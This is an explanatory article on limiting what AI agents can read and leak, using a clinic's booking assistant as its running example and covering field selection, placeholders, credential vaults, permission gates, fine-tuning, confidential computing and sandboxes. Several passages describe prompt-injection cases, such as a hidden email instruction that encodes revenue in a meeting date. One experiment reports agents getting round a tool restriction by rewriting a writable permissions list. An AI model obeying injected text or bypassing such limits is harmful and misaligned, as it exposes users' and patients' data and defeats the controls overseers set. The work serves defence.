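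With Gemini Ultra, one manipulative message cut the single agent's privacy score from 94 to 45 per cent and barely affected the split agent's. However, the split agent was less useful, failing on about one appropriate question in nine, compared with about one in ninety for the single agent. With GPT-4, splitting the agent reduced utility by less than a percentage point, but the single agent had already refused many appropriate questions.

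The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the single-agent results are weak evidence of how easily the same story would deceive a current model. Gemini Ultra had an advantage over the other models because it also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, which the researchers then checked by hand. The argument for the split doesn't depend on these results, because the attacker can't reach the selector, whichever model is used for it.

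This approach depends on trustworthy user data, and a medical record isn't trustworthy because outsiders write parts of it. A clinic could reduce the risk of an injected instruction reaching the selector by showing the selector only the field names and having ordinary software copy the values.

Cheong and colleagues classify AirGapAgent as a design that limits what an agent may use but leaves other data within reach. That criticism seems too harsh for the system Google tested, because its second model had only the selected data. It would be fair for a browser agent that stays logged in to the user's accounts.

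Later systems apply the same idea to other kinds of input. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's machine and selects which screen elements an agent sees. The filter kept about 12 per cent of the elements and cut leakage of irrelevant information by 89.9 per cent compared with showing the agent everything. *ToolMinimize* (2026) instead strips unneeded personal data from the agent's tool calls. In 90 scenarios with three models, including GPT-4o, the basic version lowered a privacy cost score by 81 to 92 per cent, and the agents still completed every task.

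Permissions can also be set for each task. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSentry, which uses templates to turn a user's request into a temporary set of rules. Each rule names an agent, a resource, an operation and the task it belongs to. AgentSentry blocks any action the rules don't allow and withdraws the permissions when the task ends. In a demonstration on a simulated Android phone, a user asked an agent to register for an app and fetch the verification code from an email. The email also told the agent to forward the user's private mail. The temporary rules let the agent read mail from the app's domain but not send any, so it finished the registration without forwarding anything. The demonstration covers one scenario and isn't a benchmark, so it doesn't show how often the generated rules would be too loose or too tight.

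### What a compromised booking agent could reveal

Suppose the receptionist asks the clinic's AI assistant to move a patient's appointment to next week. The clinic has decided in advance which fields this task needs, and the software supplies only those fields.

| Field | Why the agent needs it | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | To find the booking | That this person is a patient at the clinic |
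| Phone number | To confirm the new time | The number |
| Current appointment | To release the old slot | When the patient will be away from home |
| Clinician | To keep the same doctor | Possibly the type of illness |
| Length of appointment | To find a long enough slot | Possibly the type of treatment |
| Access needs | To book a suitable room or an interpreter | A disability, or the patient's language |
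| Free slots | To offer alternatives | How busy the clinic is |

In the worst case, an attacker controls every word the agent produces and can get everything in the right-hand column. The diagnosis, medication list, test results, letters and notes stay safe because they were never in the agent's context and no tool available for this task can fetch them. The breach is limited to one patient only if the software also restricts the task to that patient. Otherwise the attacker can have the agent look up the same seven fields for all forty thousand patients.

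The list can still reveal confidential information. If the clinician treats only cancer patients, the clinician's name gives away roughly what the chemotherapy entry would have. The clinic could have the software replace clinicians' names with calendar numbers and convert them back when it makes the booking. It could also replace the access needs with a list of suitable rooms. A compromised agent could still cancel the appointment, because these measures limit only what it can read.

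### Replacing values with placeholders

Replacing a clinician's name with a number hides the name but still lets the agent refer to that person. The technique is most useful against leaks to the model's provider, which receives the whole context. Field selection can't prevent those leaks. A drug-interaction check needs the patient's medicines but not their name, so the clinic's software can send the provider a question about "Patient 1" and put the name back when the answer returns.

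In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) built software of this kind for programming agents. It runs on the user's machine, between the agent and the provider. It replaces identifying details, such as names in file paths, with typed placeholders that keep the useful structure. For example, if a path contains the user's name, the employer's name and a file name that reveals whom the company is laying off, the provider sees placeholders for those parts but still sees the folder name "legal" and the ending ".pdf". The software replaces passwords and keys with random values in the same format. A table on the user's machine links each substitute to the original, and the software restores the original only when a local tool needs it.

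The format of the text that replaces sensitive values strongly affects whether the agent can still work. On 200 test tasks, agents succeeded 93.5 to 100 per cent of the time with the raw data, depending on the model, and 89.5 to 100 per cent with SlotGuard. When Xia and Park replaced sensitive values with generic labels, success fell to 2.5 per cent on all four models. A model may treat a key as missing if the words "API key" appear in its place.

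In Xia and Park's test, SlotGuard kept all 852 planted credentials from reaching the provider. Simple typed placeholders let through 23.5 per cent of them, mostly because keys were split into pieces or embedded in longer strings. SlotGuard catches these by tracking variants of each value through the session. But the test data was synthetic, and software can replace only what it detects. Fixed rules find a key or an email address in microseconds. A file name that is sensitive because of its meaning may need an optional local model, which takes about three-quarters of a second. Xia and Park don't guarantee that the rules and the model together find everything.

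SlotGuard also assumes that the local tools, which receive the real values, are trustworthy. An agent under an attacker's control could ask to email Patient 1's phone number to a stranger. If the software fills in the number without checking the destination, the attacker can get it even though the placeholder hid it from the provider.

### Keeping passwords and keys outside the model's environment

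To use a calendar service or a database, an agent usually needs an API key, a password that identifies one program to another. If someone pastes the key into a prompt, copies can end up in the conversation history, the logs and the agent's memory. A credential vault avoids this by never giving the key to the agent. The agent names the service, and software outside its sandbox adds the key to the request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that service.

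*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of such a vault by researchers at Corvic AI, the company that makes it. Code running in the agent's sandbox searched for keys in its own settings, 12 common file locations and its own outgoing requests. It also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, to check whether its requests included a key. It found no keys. A request to GitHub through the vault succeeded, so a failed connection doesn't explain that result. All 16 checks matched the researchers' predictions.

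The product's maker ran sixteen checks, which the researchers acknowledge are a modest basis for confidence. They didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request or when an attacker controls the registered address. One connection failed because the vault put the key in a different part of the request from where the service expected it. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't get any data.

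A vault protects the key but doesn't limit what the key gives access to. If the clinic's key opens the whole record system, an agent that never sees the key can still use it to fetch every record. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgement, before and after adding the vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. Claude Cowork partly addresses both problems. It keeps login credentials in the password store on the user's computer and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights. The token lasts for one session and can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

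### When the selection is wrong

The error rate of AirGapAgent's selector varied greatly from field to field. In the full test on Gemini Ultra, it withheld religious beliefs, sexual orientation and social security numbers every time it should have. It withheld names in only 63 per cent of the cases where it should have, ages in 50 per cent and weekly hours of exercise in 40 per cent. The average across all fields was 90 per cent. If the selector wrongly passes on a field, only the second model can still prevent its disclosure.

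The selector also needs a precise description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced descriptions such as "answering a pharmacist's questions before a flu vaccination" with a topic such as "health care", average privacy fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent, even without an attack. A clinic should therefore define the task as "move this appointment" rather than "help this patient".

If the selector withholds too much, the agent may make something up. In the job application test, three of the models Cheong and colleagues used invented an email address in every run when the summary lacked one. In Google's test, the selector never passed on whether someone had a pet when it shouldn't have, but under attack the second model declined to answer only 30 per cent of the time. A made-up answer doesn't leak the record, but an invented phone number on a booking would still cause trouble.

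Asking a person to settle doubtful cases helps if the person pays attention, but Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. Cheong and colleagues instead had a separate model check each form just before the agent submitted it. The model compared each optional field with the user's summary and deleted anything that came from elsewhere. This cut their score for unnecessary disclosure about the user from 32.4 to 1.2 per cent, with no loss in completed tasks. The check skipped required fields so that the form would still go through, but GPT-5.4 sometimes put sensitive details in them.

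### Harmless fields that combine into a sensitive fact

A selector that judges fields one at a time can approve several that are harmless separately but revealing together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third conversation, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, these details reveal that the user is going to counselling, and where and when.

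The researchers wrote 288 cases of this sort and gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact. With six different memory systems, the model stated the full fact in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases. With the memory system A-Mem, a privacy instruction reduced the rate only from 13.9 to 13.2 per cent, though it roughly halved the rate with another system, MemGPT. Masking personal values cut disclosure to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2 to 5.2 per cent. A better compromise was to substitute unrelated labels for the names and code prefixes that several records shared, which made the records harder for the model to connect. Disclosure fell to 5.6 per cent and task completion hardly changed, but the model refused about twice as many requests.

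An assistant can also reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants write routine messages, such as hotel bookings, with records of a sensitive condition in memory. A travel coordinator could infer diabetes, for example, from a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the condition in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but a second model that read only their replies identified it in 16 to 25 per cent. The test was strict, since the second model had five replies to work from and three guesses per reply, and one correct guess counted as a leak. The other two assistants in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, did worse on both measures, and Muse Spark 1.3 named the condition in 14.7 per cent of cases despite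 the instruction.

Deleting the name of the condition from the records barely helped. If a record no longer says "type 1 diabetes" but still lists insulin and a glucose monitor, the assistant has enough information to ask for the refrigerator. The clinic would have to remove everything that points to the condition. Huang and colleagues suggest doing this by filtering out memories that the task doesn't require, but they haven't tested it.

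Splitting the data among several agents may not solve the problem either. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes experiments in which no single agent held enough information to reveal a private fact, but someone who questioned several of them could piece it together. A check that reviews each answer separately would miss this kind of leak, because no single answer reveals the fact. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, concludes that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak less than any other.

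### Stored memory and open-ended tasks

Limiting the data an agent can read for one task fails if the agent remembers what it read during another. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to load a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, whatever the topic. If the clinic's assistant saves a note about a patient's chemotherapy while helping a doctor, the note may be in its context when the receptionist asks it to move an appointment, even if the clinic limited that task to the seven booking fields. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites results from the CIMemories benchmark in which the leading models of 2025 used stored attributes inappropriately at rates of up to 69 per cent.

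Memory can also preserve an attack. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in a memory file loads again each time the agent starts. The clinic can switch memory off, as Lampson's rule for confined programs would require, or have the software select fields from it for each task, as it does with other sources. Keeping a separate memory for each patient would keep one patient's data out of another's booking, but the chemotherapy note could still appear in a booking for the patient it describes.

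For some tasks, no one can select the data in advance. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an open problem in data minimisation, because a request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data the task requires, and the agent may discover this only as it works. Zhang and colleagues propose that the person who runs a workflow set its scope with a privacy reviewer, and that unclear cases go to a human. This approach suits appointments and repeat prescriptions, which the clinic handles in much the same way every day.

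Limiting the data the assistant can read works much less well when a doctor asks why a patient is always tired. The answer could be in the blood tests, the medication list, a sleep study or the psychotherapy notes. The software could release the first two and then release more when the assistant gives a reason, but a compromised assistant can give reasons too. If the doctor has to approve each release, they may soon approve them all without checking. For questions like this, the clinic may have to let the assistant read most of one patient's record and rely on other limits.

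## Limiting the people who can reach the data through the system

A doctor's question may justify reading most of a patient's record, but the receptionist should get almost none of it. If the clinic gives the AI assistant one account that can open every record, the clinic relies on the model to treat the two people differently. Alternatively, software outside the model can check who is asking and fetch only what that person could have opened without the assistant.

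### The confused deputy

A program with broad access can use that access on behalf of someone whose own access is narrow. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, after a case that Norm Hardy described in 1988 and that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

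An assistant with one powerful account can do the same thing. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee can't open the HR database, but the agent can, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee gets the salary data through the agent's access.

Unlike the compiler, which responded to the same request in the same way every time, a language model responds differently depending on the wording, and the request may not come from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user gave the first agent permission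 only to read. The payment system receives a valid login, so it makes the payment.

Checking the user's permissions helps, but it can leave too much within reach. Many business services store data for several customers, called tenants, and the program that requests data names the tenant it wants. The service then checks that the user is entitled to that tenant's data. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, show what happens when a language model fills in the name. Suppose a manager who runs six hotels asks about one of them, and text in a supplier's PDF persuades the model to request another hotel's bookings. The check passes, because the manager may see all six. If E(p) is the set of tenants that person p is entitled to, the data within an attacker's reach is

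Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over every tenant t in E(p),

where Rows(t) is the data of tenant t. One successful injection can therefore expose everything the person is entitled to see, whatever they were working on.

Baig and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 373 trials and eight model configurations. In 41 of the trials, the model had a plausible reason to read another tenant's data. It tried in 26, and each time the service correctly checked the user's entitlement and returned the data. The researchers then removed the tenant's name from the tool's inputs and had the software take it from the user's login, so the model could no longer request another tenant's data through the tool. But in 12 of 56 trials, agents got around the tool by rewriting the session's list of permitted tenants, which the set-up had left writable. The researchers conclude that the list needs a cryptographic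 signature that the agent can't forge.

The clinic could use the same design for patient numbers. When a doctor has a chart open, the software can take the number from the chart and ignore any number the model supplies.

### Checking permissions before a document enters the context

Assistants that answer questions about an organisation's documents usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the collection for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the context. The search ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, found that retrieval without a permission check returned another tenant's data in 98 to 100 per cent of their probes. To be safe, the software should return document d to user u in answer to query q only if

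relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the organisation's access policy.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, set out the order in which this should happen, using a clinic as their example. Combined with Arceo and Narsing's design, the procedure runs as follows:

1. When the clinic stores a document, the software attaches a label that lists the roles that may read it and the patient it concerns.
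2. When someone logs in, the login system tells the retrieval software that person's role and patients. Neither the user nor the model can edit this information.
3. The search produces a list of candidate documents, by identifier only.
4. A gate compares each candidate's label with the user's role and patients, and refuses the document unless the policy allows it.
5. The software fetches the text of the permitted documents and adds it to the context.
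6. The software repeats the check on every turn, so that a long conversation doesn't carry text across to someone who may not see it.

Thornton and colleagues' gate requires both a suitable role and an assignment to the patient, so a doctor can't browse the charts of a colleague's patients. The gate doesn't use the question in its decision, so rephrasing it can't change the result. The researchers tested all 2,520 combinations of 24 invented people and 105 invented documents. The gate allowed the 259 requests that the policy permitted and refused the other 2,261. This confirms that the code matches the policy, and the researchers don't claim that it shows anything else.

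The weakest alternative is to retrieve everything and tell the model what to withhold. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules applied at once. Current models would probably do better, but the confidential text would already be in the context, and a user could try to persuade the model to reveal it with the tactics that defeated SPR-D2.

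Many systems use a design between these two, searching everything and then removing the results the user is not allowed to see. This is easy to add to an existing search engine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers it insufficient alone, because the store has already released the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites a study in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of queries.

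Late filtering also makes the assistant less useful. Suppose a doctor treats 800 of the clinic's 40,000 patients and searches for notes that mention fatigue. If the search takes the ten best matches from all patients and the matches are spread evenly, each has a 2 per cent chance of belonging to one of the doctor's patients. The chance that none does is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, so the doctor would usually get no results even if their patients' records contained good matches. A search restricted to the doctor's patients from the start would find them.

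Databases can apply such a restriction themselves. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, moved the check into the database engine, and leakage between tenants fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only two leaks, so the result alone proves little. The stronger argument is that the database adds the filter to every query, so a programmer can't cause a leak by forgetting to add it to a new feature.

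For its most sensitive documents, an organisation can keep a separate store that ordinary searches don't cover. The drawback of separate stores is duplication. If each role has its own search index, a document that five roles may read takes up space in five indexes, according to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026). The clinic could keep only psychotherapy notes in a separate store and filter everything else by label.

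Arceo and Narsing also recommend running the whole loop of model calls and tool calls on the server. If it runs on the user's computer, the user can modify the program and skip the check.

### Who decides what the labels say

The gate enforces whatever labels the documents have, and labelling forty thousand patients' documents by hand would take a long time. A clinic might instead have a language model label them once, in advance. Thornton and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same 105 documents, along with guidance on which roles normally need which information. They ran one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, both with and without extended reasoning. The gate then applied each model's labels to the same 2,520 requests.

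| Model | Sensitivity level correct | List of permitted roles correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
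| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were fairly good at describing how sensitive a document was but much worse at listing who should read it. GPT-5.4 wrongly released the fewest documents, but it also blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests, which would make the assistant useless to many of the staff. Taking a majority vote over five runs barely helped Opus 4.8, and with Sonnet 5 it led to more wrongly released documents than any single run had.

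Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's text doesn't determine who may read it. A blood test looks the same whether or not the clinic lets its nurses see blood tests, so even a more capable model can't determine from the text who has permission. One person wrote the reference labels, and another might have disagreed with some of them. Such disagreement can't explain the last column, though, because that column compares each model only with itself.

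The researchers also asked the models to judge 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The most accurate model's judgments matched the courts' 87.8 per cent of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive part of each label and an accountable person could approve the list of readers, but they haven't tested this.

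### Two ways Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed confidential material

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's emails and files with the user's own permissions. In November 2024, a news report described customers who discovered that Copilot let staff read HR documents and chief executives' emails. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of a leak during routine use. The permission check had worked, but the companies had given far too many people access to the files. Few had noticed before Copilot made the files easy to find, because an employee previously had to know that a file existed and where to look.

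Correcting the permissions fixes the problem but can take a large company months. In the meantime, an administrator can use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide a whole site of documents from Copilot. Staff who know where the files are can still open them directly.

Companies can label an email confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat ignored this rule for messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads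 in those folders, including messages from other people.

Microsoft said in a statement carried by WFMD, an American radio station, that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is a fair description of the permissions, since Copilot was summarising users' own mailboxes back to them. But the companies had set the rule to keep the text away from the AI system altogether. Once a confidential email is in the context, the model can repeat it in a document meant for others, or an attacker can use it through an injected instruction.

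In the 2024 cases, customers could fix the problem themselves by tightening their permissions. In 2026 the labels and the rule were already correct, so customers had to wait for Microsoft. As the 2026 fault shows, a check with a bug can let through everything of a certain kind until somebody fixes it, whereas a model that usually complies leaks now and then. Such a bug is at least easy to test for. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot declined to disclose the contents. The site points out that Microsoft could easily have run a similar test on the Sent Items folder before release.

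### Confidential data learned in training

Permission checks at retrieval don't cover what a model has already learned. Some organisations fine-tune a model, meaning they continue its training on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft say that a model absorbs specialist knowledge better this way than from retrieved passages, and that each request needs less context. But every document adjusts the same weights, with no record of what each one contributed. If the clinic trains a model on payroll files and patient letters, no software can find the payroll part and withhold it from the receptionist. Anyone who can query the model may get some of it back, word for word or in paraphrase, possibly without trying.

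Differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what a model learns from any one record, doesn't solve this problem. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For k related records, the factor can be as large as e^(kε). If 20 memos discuss the same planned redundancies and ε is 1, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million, which gives no practical protection. Bhatt and colleagues argue that business secrets are usually spread over many documents.

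The simplest safe rule is to give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training data. Choosing those documents is difficult. If the clinic trains on everything, perhaps nobody is entitled to use the model, and if it trains only on what all staff may read, the model learns little. Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. They prefer the pair with the highest score, which is the number of people multiplied by the number of documents. Suppose all 50 of the clinic's staff may read 200 treatment protocols, and its 12 doctors may also read 3,000 referral letters. A model for everyone scores 50 × 200 = 10,000, and a model for the doctors scores 12 × 3,200 = 38,400. The clinic would therefore train the doctors' model, which the receptionist can't use.

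Finding the best pair is computationally hard in general, so the researchers use a shortcut. For each existing access list, they collect all the documents that everyone on it may read, then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. They choose the best of the resulting pairs. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. The method suits organisations where a few access lists cover many files. It would suit the clinic badly if each doctor may open only their own patients' letters, because no doctor could then use a model trained on all the letters. Access lists also change, and Bhatt and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

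The other option is to train a separate component for each group of documents. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) does this with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Each adapter learns from one group of documents, and software outside the model switches on only the adapters that match the user's login. In tests of an earlier system, *AdapterSwap* (2024), Llama-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 2.4 to 15.2 when it completed restricted documents without the relevant adapter.

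Jayaraman and colleagues tested their design on two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and five text collections. They measured how well an auditor could tell from the model's outputs which group's adapter was active, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With one group active, scores on four of the collections ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, depending on the auditor's method. On the fifth, where all the groups held similar medical articles, they ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. When the researchers trained a model to obey a tag in the prompt, such as "use domain 1", instead of using separate adapters, the scores were close to guessing.

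These scores confirm that the software switched adapters properly. The protection comes from the design, since an adapter that isn't running can't affect the answer. That protection fails if users can tamper with their logins, but Jayaraman and colleagues assume they can't.

Separate adapters work less well for people who belong to several groups. The researchers tried running two adapters together, merging them into one, and training a new adapter on both groups' documents. On a set of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate with the right adapters than with the wrong ones by 20 percentage points when two adapters ran together, 18 when they were merged and 59 when a new one was trained. Training a new adapter for every combination gives much better answers, but ten groups have up to 1,023 combinations. A real organisation would need far fewer, but Jayaraman and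 colleagues still found the approach hard to extend beyond a handful of groups. In *PermDoRA* (2026), which builds on this work, running time grows in proportion to the number of active groups.

Leaving patient records out of training would be simpler for most of what the clinic does. The clinic could fine-tune a model on the treatment protocols that all staff may read, and fetch records through the permission check when someone needs them. If a doctor moves to another clinic, an administrator can end the doctor's access by changing one entry, without retraining the model.

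### Administrators and the provider's staff

A permission check limits the people who use the assistant, but the people who run it can usually get around the check. An administrator at the clinic can read the conversation logs or edit the labels. Arceo and Narsing say their design does not cover insiders with access to the infrastructure. When a provider hosts the model, the clinic also has to consider the provider's staff.

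Encryption ordinarily protects data on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks. But the machine has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and someone who controls the machine can then read it from memory. Confidential computing is a set of techniques for preventing this. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so other software on the machine, including the host operating system, can read only encrypted data.

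The customer also needs to know what is running inside the protected area, because encrypted memory does not protect the data if the program itself sends it to an administrator. In a procedure called remote attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded when the machine starts and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The customer's device verifies the signature, compares the fingerprint with those of published software, and only then sends its data, encrypted so that only that machine can read it. The software must also have no administrator login, since anyone who could log in could get the data from the running program.

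Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers have no remote login, even for engineers dealing with an outage, and they delete a request's data after answering it. Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect and lists every release in a public log, and iPhones send data only to servers whose software is in the log. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for phone features. It combines encrypted memory with remote attestation and blocks administrators from reaching the data. Both services support the companies' own consumer features, so the clinic couldn't move its assistant to either one, but it could rent machines with similar protection from a cloud provider.

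Confidential computing reduces the number of people the clinic has to trust, but the clinic still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the software. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of bugs. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server defeated these hardware protections. Because the protected program still answers anyone who logs in, the clinic needs its permission check as much as before.

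Encryption in ordinary software can protect data from other people and agents that handle it. In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) have the tool that reads a database encrypt each value before any agent receives it, with a key that only the entitled readers hold. In their example, an HR agent requests the salary of an employee called Aron for his manager, but the request is mistakenly for a colleague called Aaron. The assistant fetches the wrong salary, but Aron's manager can't decrypt it. Agents reasoned correctly in at least 84 per cent of 914 test scenarios, and the encryption kept the data private in all of them, even when the agents made mistakes. However, an agent can't reason about a value it can't read, so this version suits fetching and forwarding data but wouldn't help the clinic's assistant work out why a patient is tired.

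### Entitled users, stolen accounts and outsiders' text

Permission checks cannot stop a doctor who is entitled to a record from copying it out and selling it. Only 16 of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey considered an authorised user as the attacker. Limits on what the assistant may say to an authorised user are also weak. For users who may draw on a document but not quote it, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed passages matching the source. Copying of long passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from the open model Qwen3-8B.

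Thornton and colleagues' gate relies on the login system to identify the user correctly, so someone who steals a doctor's password passes every check. Assigning patients to doctors limits the damage, because a thief using the account of the doctor in the earlier example could reach 800 records instead of 40,000. The clinic could reduce the damage further with the limit of one record per conversation and an alarm when an account opens unusually many records.

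An outsider without an account can still get data out if their text reaches the session of someone who has one. Bhatt and colleagues describe an employee, Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. Bob's message contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and work the figure into the reply. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, and the permission check passes because she is entitled to read it. The draft proposes a meeting on a date that encodes the revenue. Alice reviews the draft, sees nothing odd, and sends the figure to Bob without knowing it.

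The researchers propose checking the permissions of everyone who will receive the result. When Alice replies to Bob, the assistant may use only documents that both of them can read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to more. If Charlie is copied in, he must be able to read them too. This stops the leak however cleverly Bob hides the instruction, because the revenue figure never enters the assistant's context.

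It would also get in the way of ordinary work. A patient's insurer has no access to the clinic's files, so a doctor who uses the assistant to write to the insurer would have to approve every document it draws on. The rule also requires the software to identify the recipients. An email lists its recipients, but if the assistant can open web pages while it drafts the reply, it can send text to a server that is not on that list.

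## Blocking and filtering outgoing network connections

The assistant's requests for web pages can carry confidential data out of the clinic. The clinic can route this outgoing traffic, called egress, through software that can block requests regardless of what the model writes. How much the software can block depends on where it sits on the route and how much of each request it can read.

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug interaction, and the assistant requests a page from an online drug reference. The assistant's tools run in a sandbox that the clinic rents from Vercel, a cloud company. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes most of the route that the request would take:

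1. The model writes a tool call containing the page's address. The software that runs the tools can refuse the call if this task doesn't include web access.
2. A program in the sandbox starts to carry out the call. If the sandbox has no network connection, the request fails here.
3. The program looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The firewall can refuse to look up a name that isn't on the clinic's list.
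4. The program opens an encrypted connection. Its first message gives the site's name unencrypted, and the firewall checks the name against the list before connecting.
5. For sites the clinic has selected, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) decrypts the request. It can refuse the request because of the operation, the account or the text, and otherwise encrypts it again and sends it on.
6. The drug reference receives the request and can refuse it if the login lacks permission. After this point the clinic has no control over the data.

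The firewall runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox, so code inside the sandbox can't switch it off. It also redirects every connection to itself, so a program can't avoid it by ignoring its settings.

Some of an agent's tools run outside the network that a firewall filters. Claude Cowork, for example, can use connectors that run on another company's servers, and its virtual machine can't control what those servers do. If a clinic connects its assistant to a hosted translation service, a firewall can block the assistant's requests to the service, but it can't stop the service from passing on the data it receives.

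### Containers, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. A program that exploits a flaw in a shared kernel may escape its sandbox.

A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network but normally uses the host's kernel. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in containers on its own servers and adds gVisor, software that handles most of the requests a program would otherwise make to the kernel. The container's files last for one session, and code inside it can't open anything on the user's computer.

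An operating-system sandbox is a lighter option in which the program runs directly on the user's computer and the operating system refuses certain actions. Claude Code uses one because programmers want the agent to work with their own files and commands, and the sandbox adds almost no delay. Inside it, the agent can read files, can write only within the project's folder, and has no network access by default. Since the agent can read files, keeping them confidential depends mostly on blocking the network.

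A process outside this sandbox decides, command by command, whether to apply the limits. This flexibility is a weakness, because a persuasive injected instruction or a hasty click can get a command to run without them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders also reported three flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project's folder, because Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up. Anthropic now delays that step until the user accepts.

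A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through another layer to reach the host. Anthropic chose this design for Cowork, whose users are office workers and can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. The virtual machine takes longer to start, and its isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring the agent inside. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

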